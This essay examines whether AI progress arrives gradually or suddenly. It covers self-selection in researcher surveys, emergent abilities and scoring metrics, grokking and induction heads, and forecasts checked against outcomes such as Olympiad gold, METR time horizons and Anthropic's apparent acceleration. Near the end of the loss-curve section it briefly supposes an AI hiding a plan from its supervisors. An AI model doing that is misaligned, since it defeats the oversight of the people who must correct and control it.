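Even a good survey that found more gradualists among ML-trained researchers would not show that the training caused the difference, because people who already expect gradual progress may be more likely to enter the field. Suppose that 500 students already lean towards gradual progress and 500 lean towards sudden jumps. Machine learning attracts 60 percent of the first 500 and 40 percent of the others, and the rest study mathematics or philosophy. The machine-learning group then has 300 gradualists out of 500, and the other group has 200 out of 500. If nobody changes their mind, a survey ten years later will still find that 60 percent of the ML-trained people are gradualists, compared with 40 percent of the others.

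People select themselves again when they enter AI safety. Someone who expects a sudden jump may see little point in experiments on present systems, and could prefer theory or leave safety research altogether despite excellent machine-learning training. Someone who expects gradual progress has more reason to think the experiments worthwhile. The experimental side of the field would therefore fill with gradualists because the work suits their views, and it would look as if their training had caused those views.

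Finally, people choose whether to answer surveys. Respondents to an earlier, widely cited poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that only 31 percent of those contacted replied, and that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the poll's creators. People who attend such conferences probably take the subject more seriously than most.

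AI Impacts took more care over this. Its invitations were vague about the topic, and in 2023 only about 10 percent of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. But the 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 years for a sample of those who did not reply. The most experienced researchers were therefore somewhat underrepresented, and any effect of a long career should be strongest in them.

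A before-and-after comparison would deal with some of these problems. Researchers could ask students about takeoff before they started a doctorate in machine learning, ask them again several years later, and do the same with students of mathematics, philosophy and economics. Suppose the share of gradualists rose from 60 to 70 percent among the machine-learning students and from 40 to 45 percent among the others. The estimated effect of the training would be

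(70 − 60) − (45 − 40) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting the other group's change removes the shared effect of events such as the release of a much better model. Students who work with AI every day probably notice such events more and hear more arguments about them, so some of the effect on them would remain.

The researchers would also need to compare people of similar age who entered their fields at about the same time. Someone who began in 2013 has seen different systems from someone who began in 2023, regardless of field. They would need to account for employer too, since staff at a leading AI company may see unreleased models and often have a financial stake in continued progress. And they should ask what participants have read, because a machine-learning student who has spent two years on AI safety forums doesn't show the effect of machine-learning training alone.

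The questions would have to separate continuity from speed. For example, participants could say whether AI will be able to do about half of an AI researcher's work for at least a year before it can do all of it, and separately how long the whole process will take. Researchers should examine individual answers before any averages. If ten people each expect a benchmark score to jump from 10 to 90 percent in a different year of the same decade, their average forecast rises by 8 percentage points a year, even though none of them expects gradual progress.

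Such a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 percent gradualists in one and 50 percent in the other, at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is feasible by the standards of AI Impacts' surveys, but most comparisons so far have included far fewer specialists.

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. The closest is *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which resurveyed people from the 2016 survey in 2019 and matched 49 people's answers from the two years. AI Impacts also planned to follow the same people over time in 2022. Both projects can show how researchers' forecasts change as AI advances. But the participants had already published at machine-learning conferences before they first answered, so neither project can show what they expected before their training.

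Random assignment would give stronger evidence still. Some programmes that train AI safety researchers have more suitable applicants than places, and one of them could choose among those applicants by lottery. If most people in both groups answered a follow-up survey, self-selection could not explain any later difference in expectations between those admitted and those not. But the difference would be an effect of the whole programme, including the mentors and new friends. A few months of training may also change people's expectations much less than a doctorate would, and many applicants would already have met Christiano's and Yudkowsky's arguments.

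## Does a smooth loss curve mean smooth gains in ability?

Researchers trained in machine learning may be right to expect gradual progress, whatever led them to expect it. Whether they are right depends partly on how well the curves they learned from match progress in the abilities that matter, such as writing a working program or breaking into a computer network. Simple arithmetic shows that steady progress on one measure can look like a jump on another, and many jumps can add up to a smooth curve.

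### Long tasks and small skills

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and an AI system must get every step right to complete it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps before the first mistake | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 12% |
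| 0.95 | 12 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 18 | 82% |

Someone who records only completed tasks sees the system go from almost useless to fairly reliable, while someone who counts steps sees it get 4, 8, 12 and then 18 steps into the same task. A customer mostly cares about completed tasks, but the step count is much easier to extrapolate. It can also give the kind of warning that Kulveit and Shah hope for. With a 0.90 chance of success at each step, a system would fail most of its attempts at a dangerous 20-step task, often after several correct steps, and developers who examined the failures would see how close it was getting.

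A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a language model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. One might be a fact, and another the rule for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a given piece or lacks it. Larger models acquire more of them, starting with the ones that help most often. If the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model with n skills has a reducible loss roughly proportional to

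n^(−α)

This has the same form as a scaling law, even though the model acquired each skill in a single step. The steps are too small to see in the loss curve. When a model with n skills learns the next one, it removes only about α/n of its reducible loss. For real language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083, so a model with 1,000 skills would lower its reducible loss by less than 0.01 percent by learning one more, even if that skill let it do long division.

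One experiment trained a small network on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd or an even number. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each one, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

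The results for language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 10 million tokens, or pieces of text. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but more often it fell at several. This could mean that predicting most text draws on many separate skills, or that models learn gradually. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of subtasks from first principles, but its model suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. The quantization model therefore shows that a smooth loss curve is compatible with skills that appear suddenly, but it doesn't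 establish that most skills do.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected the best-known examples of sudden gains in ability. They adapted Steinhardt's general definition of emergence and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published scores from five model families against the computing power used in training.

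On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

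Results on the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show that a flat line can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, after Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. But the larger model used about ten times as much computing power as the smaller one, and with no model in between, the graph can't show whether the ability rose suddenly or gradually.

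Wei and colleagues recognised that the scoring method might partly explain why scores jumped. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an almost correct answer. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss was already falling in models that still scored close to chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the scale at which scores would rise, and because scores also jumped on many classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a category.

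In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in ability come mainly from how answers are scored. They considered a model whose loss per token falls smoothly as it grows. Its chance of getting a five-digit answer exactly right is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power, so the score stays near zero and then climbs, as in the 20-step task. To test this, they gave GPT-3 models addition and multiplication problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they counted only exact answers, but it improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong.

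"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that even the smallest models tested beat chance on exact answers once the test had enough problems to detect it. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. If a model gives the right option a probability of 34 percent and a wrong one 36 percent, it scores zero. If the two figures swap, it scores one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under either exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. For LaMDA, the jumps they examined disappeared when they scored the model's probabilities directly. They also created jumps on purpose. The errors of some small image networks fell smoothly with size, but the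 networks seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only the images reproduced to within a fixed error.

This is strong evidence that the scoring method produced many of the reported jumps, but the jumps can still matter. A bank can't use a program that gets only most of the digits in a balance right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and say that language models might still have emergent abilities. Their result is most useful to forecasters, who can look for a smoother measure that underlies the one they care about.

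Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, during training, using two continuous scores based on the probabilities the models gave to each answer. Even these scores showed no visible improvement as the loss fell, until it dropped below a certain threshold.

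### Sudden changes during training

Steinhardt's example of grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on new examples, comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The training loss was already very low before the jump, so it gave little indication that the jump was coming. The smaller the dataset, the more training the network needed before it generalised.

The gain looks sudden partly because people plot training steps on a logarithmic axis. In the case Steinhardt described, accuracy on new examples began to climb after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by 1 million. On a logarithmic axis, that looks like a short climb after a long plateau, but the climb could have taken up to about 900,000 steps, nine times as long as the plateau.

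In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in grokking to a mismatch between the training loss and the loss on new examples, which vary differently with the overall size of a network's parameters. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial problems. The effect therefore isn't confined to arithmetic, but researchers can't assume that every skill will arrive this way.

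*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports an abrupt change during the training of ordinary language models. An induction head is a part of the model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, it helps the model complete the name "Dursley" once the name has appeared.

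The researchers measured how well a model uses what it has just read by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Loss was lower on the 500th token, and the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 while the model trained on its first 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed roughly constant. Because loss is a logarithm, a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. For large models, the whole change happened within perhaps the first 2 percent of training.

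Induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models, which can't normally form these heads, showed the change only after the researchers altered the models' design to make the heads possible. Removing the heads from small, simplified models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

This change appears on the loss curve as a small bump. Olsson and colleagues point out that a skill must affect a lot of text to be visible there, and that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic". If one token in 10,000 involved arithmetic, and the loss on those tokens suddenly fell from 2.3 to 0.1, the average loss would fall by about 0.0002.

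Even abrupt changes can come at predictable times. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified model, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length makes the wait about four times as long, so a researcher could use runs with shorter contexts to estimate when the head will appear in runs with longer ones.

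Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for changes too small to affect the overall loss curve. They separated the loss by example and by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, then grouped examples that improved at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss revealed only the positions of the digits, while the finer breakdown also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. They also found meaningful groups in a model trained on English. This directly supports the idea that a smooth average can hide sudden learning, but a method that searches for simultaneous drops in loss can't show what proportion of learning happens this way.

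### Predicting ability from loss

The dispute about emergence has become increasingly practical because developers want to predict how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks (39 percent). Prediction failed on the other 28 (61 percent), but only some of those failures were sudden jumps. In the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, varied erratically, or showed no trend.

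Small changes in an experiment could also change the pattern. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and differed in other details. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which training dataset seemed better.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, describes a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability when the training data stay the same, even across models of different sizes and designs. This is useful for comparing models, but it does not guarantee gradual progress, because two models with the same loss could have the same ability even if that ability appears abruptly at a particular loss. Developers may also change the data between generations of models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

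Abilities are hard to forecast partly because small models often score zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that many people took emergence as evidence that abilities can't be forecast, and it lists several ways around the problem. Some researchers use tests sensitive enough to detect very small chances of success. Others give small models extra training on a task so that the ability appears earlier.

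In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give small models hints, such as part of a worked solution, before they answer. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing half the solution raises scores as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would. The score of a small model given half the solution is then a rough estimate of what a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would score alone.

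The researchers used hinted tests to forecast how a family of models called Delphi would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until their training reached about 10^22 operations. Using hinted scores from models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the researchers predicted the unhinted score of a model with 1,000 times as much computing power to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary forecast from unhinted scores was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

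This is good evidence for gradualists, because it shows that measurable progress can continue for several orders of magnitude while the official score stays near zero. But the forecasts were retrospective, and the method needs hints from either correct solutions or a stronger model, so it would be harder to apply to an ability that no person or AI can yet demonstrate.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of jump, between models of the same size. Most scaling studies train only one or a few models at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the random seed among those of the same size, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had clearly learned the task and one that had not. The share that succeeded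 mostly rose gradually with model size.

In a made-up example, 10 percent of training runs succeed at one model size, 50 percent at the next and 90 percent at the largest. If successful runs score 100 and the others score 0, the average score rises from 10 to 50 to 90. But a developer who trains only one model at each size will see only scores of 0 or 100, and might conclude the ability appears at a definite scale.

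The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture that included MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some versions scored close to zero and others reached at least the level of guessing. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times larger relearned the test consistently. Repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so it is unclear how much chance affects the largest models. A company that trains only one such model may not find out that another run would have turned out differently.

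### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group, is the largest study of how gradually AI improves at ordinary work. It contrasts two patterns. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain kind to completing nearly all of them. In a rising tide, it improves more gradually across many tasks at once.

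The researchers began with 18,786 tasks from a US Department of Labor database and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task that included all the necessary information. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models attempting each example.

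People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. In 60,845 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

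To distinguish waves from tides, the researchers looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the formula

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

where p is the chance of an acceptable answer and T is the time a person would need. If β is strongly negative, AI handles short tasks well and fails at long ones, with a fairly narrow range in between. Progress moves that range towards longer tasks, and each length of task goes through a rapid improvement as the range passes. If β is close to zero, tasks of all lengths improve together.

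Mertens and colleagues estimated β at −0.27. When they analysed METR's data on research and software tasks in the same way, they got −1.08. Starting from a task with a 60 percent success rate, the two slopes imply:

| Length of task | Success with β = −0.27 | Success with β = −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |
| 1,000 times as long | 40% | 6% |

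The slope is much shallower than the 20-step calculation would suggest. If a ten-hour task consisted of ten one-hour tasks, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and all of them had to succeed, the chance of completing it would be 0.6 percent. Evidently, most of the work in the study did not have that structure, or the workers were willing to overlook some mistakes.

Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, and the best models of the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on more than 70 percent. Larger models outperformed smaller ones most on short tasks. Success varied by occupation, from about 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

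Mertens and colleagues also estimate that the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The doubling time is this short largely because the slope is shallow, so a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. With METR's slope, the same improvement in the odds of success would double the length only about every 11 months. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that pace continued, success on most of the tasks would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

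Each example in the study was short and self-contained, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They could not open files, use software or work with other people, so the study may not have captured the parts of long jobs in which errors build up. Most workers estimated a task's length after seeing the AI's answers. Errors in those estimates would make the slope look shallower, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that a typical error would have to be implausibly large, a factor of 5.5, to explain the difference from METR's result. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks more often have one right answer. The study also tested only models released before 2026.

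The averaging problem applies to this study too. Each task had at most two examples, and only five models attempted each example, so the researchers could not follow one task closely through successive generations of models. If AI mastered individual tasks suddenly but at widely scattered times, the average could still rise smoothly. The results are good evidence against a surge that affects most tasks of a certain length at once, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular worker's main task might go from impossible to routine in a single release.

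A crashing wave is also more gradual than its name suggests. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's pattern as a change from "succeeding almost never to almost always in just a few years". With a slope of −1.08, a task on which AI succeeds 10 percent of the time is about 10,000 times as long as one on which it succeeds 90 percent of the time. For AI to go from 10 to 90 percent success on a single task, the length of task it can handle would have to double 13 or 14 times. Such progress could be very disruptive but would still be continuous in Kulveit's sense.

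### How much the curves should affect a prior

We would expect a smooth loss curve whether models learned every skill gradually or learned thousands of skills suddenly at different times, so the curve gives little reason to favour either possibility. A sudden rise in an exact-match score is also ambiguous, because it could come from a new skill or from steady improvement at each step. A researcher who has watched hundreds of loss curves has good grounds for predicting the next one, but needs other evidence to predict when a model will be able to do something new.

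Evidence on whether abilities improve smoothly might come from partial scores, hinted tests, repeated training runs, or the same tasks given to many successive models. So far, broad measures appear to improve gradually, though particular skills may still change suddenly. The implications for takeoff depend on whether broad progress or particular skills matter more. AI research requires many different skills, so AI's overall contribution to it could grow fairly smoothly even if each skill arrived suddenly. But if the danger depends on one ability, such as hiding a plan from the system's supervisors, smooth average progress in other abilities would offer little reassurance.

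## How predictions from trends compared with events, 2021 to 2026

If AI progress is regular enough to extrapolate, people who extrapolated it should have forecast well. A few made numerical forecasts in 2021 and 2022 that anyone can now check. Most were too low, although AI often passed through the intermediate levels that gradualists expect.

### Olympiad gold and the MATH benchmark

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one near-term question on which they clearly differed, which was whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more. Christiano settled on 8 percent, and gave a 4 percent chance to AI solving the hardest problem on the paper.

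In February 2022, Christiano published these figures and explained how he would respond if AI won gold. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano thought he might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. He would change his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

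In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the lowest score that earned gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. A DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem of the 2024 contest, but Christiano's rules counted the third problem as the hardest that year, and the system took far longer than contestants were allowed.

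The 2024 system scored 28 points, earning a silver medal and falling one point short of gold. AI therefore reached silver a year before gold, much as a gradualist would expect. Christiano was wrong about the speed, but the result is little evidence against his belief in continuity. It is also modest evidence for Yudkowsky, who gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of success but did not predict that it would succeed.

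Christiano made a broader forecast in the discussion after the debate. He expected larger models and known techniques to bring continuous improvement in theorem proving and in automating research, but thought AI would still be below human level at both in five years. Almost five years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He had badly underestimated the pace of progress, at least in theorem proving.

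Steinhardt ran a larger test. In 2021 he paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best published score was 6.9 percent. Another was MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. These were the forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
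| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had predicted that MATH scores would reach 52 percent in 2025, so progress they expected to take four years took about one. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. But progress was slower than predicted on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google built by training PaLM, its general language model, further on scientific and mathematical text. This training raised the score from 8.8 to 33.6 percent. Having the model write many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer raised it to 50.3 percent. With the same voting method, versions with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters scored 25.4, 43.4 and 50.3 percent. These scores form a fairly regular curve when plotted against model size, but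 they appear as one very large jump on a graph of records by date, and forecasters in 2021 had only the dates to work with.

Most of the contest's entrants were general forecasters, so it doesn't show that machine-learning training makes people worse at forecasting. Steinhardt knew the field much better than most of them, but his reaction suggests he would have guessed lower than they did. This is a small piece of evidence that his training did not protect him from the same mistake.

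### Time horizons and the capabilities index

Because models eventually score close to the maximum on benchmarks such as MATH, forecasters have turned to measures with no obvious maximum. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each system's success rate against the human time and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the system's own working time may differ.

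In March 2025, METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, had a horizon of about one hour. Extending the trend by a year gives

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of around 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast. Someone who assumed a doubling every four months, based only on recent models, would have predicted eight hours, which is much closer but still too low. The 12-hour figure is uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. This problem has grown as models have improved. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

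The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Its makers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, use a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, while one two units above it succeeds 88 percent of the time. As long as some models have taken both an old test and a new one, researchers can put the two on the same scale. The index therefore avoids the break that normally appears when a harder benchmark replaces an easier one.

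Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests extrapolation on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's record, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

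Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a one-off jump in performance, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line would have missed both the jump and the faster rise.

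The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which Epoch AI suggests is unlike the work developers have recently trained them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might have been hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check.

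Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. The choice between them matters a lot for takeoff, because the lines imply steady progress at a higher speed, while some of the curves imply progress that keeps accelerating. The data through early 2026 were not enough to tell which was right.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch's scores. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. In the Opus 4.7 system card, a document describing tests of the model, Anthropic compared both models with a straight line it had fitted to eight of its earlier leading models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year.

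Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line. In time, that is

5.8/13.6 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line, less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump, perhaps because Anthropic had trained a larger model. It could have been part of a faster trend that had already begun. Or its score could have been too high by chance. These explanations predict different scores for later models of the same kind. If the slope had doubled to 27.2 points a year, for example, it would have needed to do so in early November 2025 to put a model 5.8 points ahead by April. The table shows how many points above the old line later models would then be:

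| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope doubled in November 2025 | 5.8 | 12.6 | 19.4 |
| Chance | 5.8 | about 0 | about 0 |

In April, nobody outside Anthropic could distinguish between them. The company split its record into an earlier and a later trend, but the result depended heavily on where it put the break. Progress had sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3, with the break one model later. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the difference between two models announced about two months apart.

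Opus 4.7's performance seems to be evidence for a jump or chance, because a faster trend should have improved it too. But Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a larger class of model than the Opus series, so the comparison is not fair. There had also been little time for Mythos Preview to help anyone build Opus 4.7. Anthropic's calculation of the speed-up left out Opus 4.7 because it counts only models that set a new record. A graph of records includes every unusually good result and omits the ordinary one that follows, so readers can easily see a lasting acceleration where there is none.

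### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models and internal data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

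Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate that the slope of Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

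The unreleased models kept moving further from the earlier trend line, which a single jump at Mythos cannot explain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that the trend changed only once, with a step at Mythos.

But a jump and a steeper slope can occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph under several assumptions. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the scores quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the factor to 1.69. dprkay also said the apparent pattern might be noise, since the error bars were large and the acceleration matched what people already expected.

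METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators were confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation. Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public can mainly examine the scores, which do not show who or what produced the improvement.

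The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The frontier across all models began advancing about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI sped up, while Anthropic did not. Anthropic sped up by about the same factor in late 2025 and took the lead. On this account, each company accelerated once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces reasoning models.

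If nostalgebraist is right, the steeper slope may last without getting any steeper. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further and the slope should keep getting steeper. METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 fits nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began, but METR thinks AI has since become the main cause.

Revenue can also appear to accelerate when the leading company changes. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold.

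Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Over three years, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and then 1,429, growing by factors of 4.1, 4.9 and 6.4, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate will level off near tenfold once the faster company makes up nearly all of the total, but a forecaster who extended only the combined curve would expect growth to keep accelerating past that.

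### A bend in the loss curve

Machine-learning researchers have more reason to expect regularity in loss than in any other measure. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

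A fall of 0.022 means the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text rises by about 2 percent, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by about 17 percent. After February 2026, OpenAI's models improved as much on this measure in seven or eight weeks as they previously had in a year.

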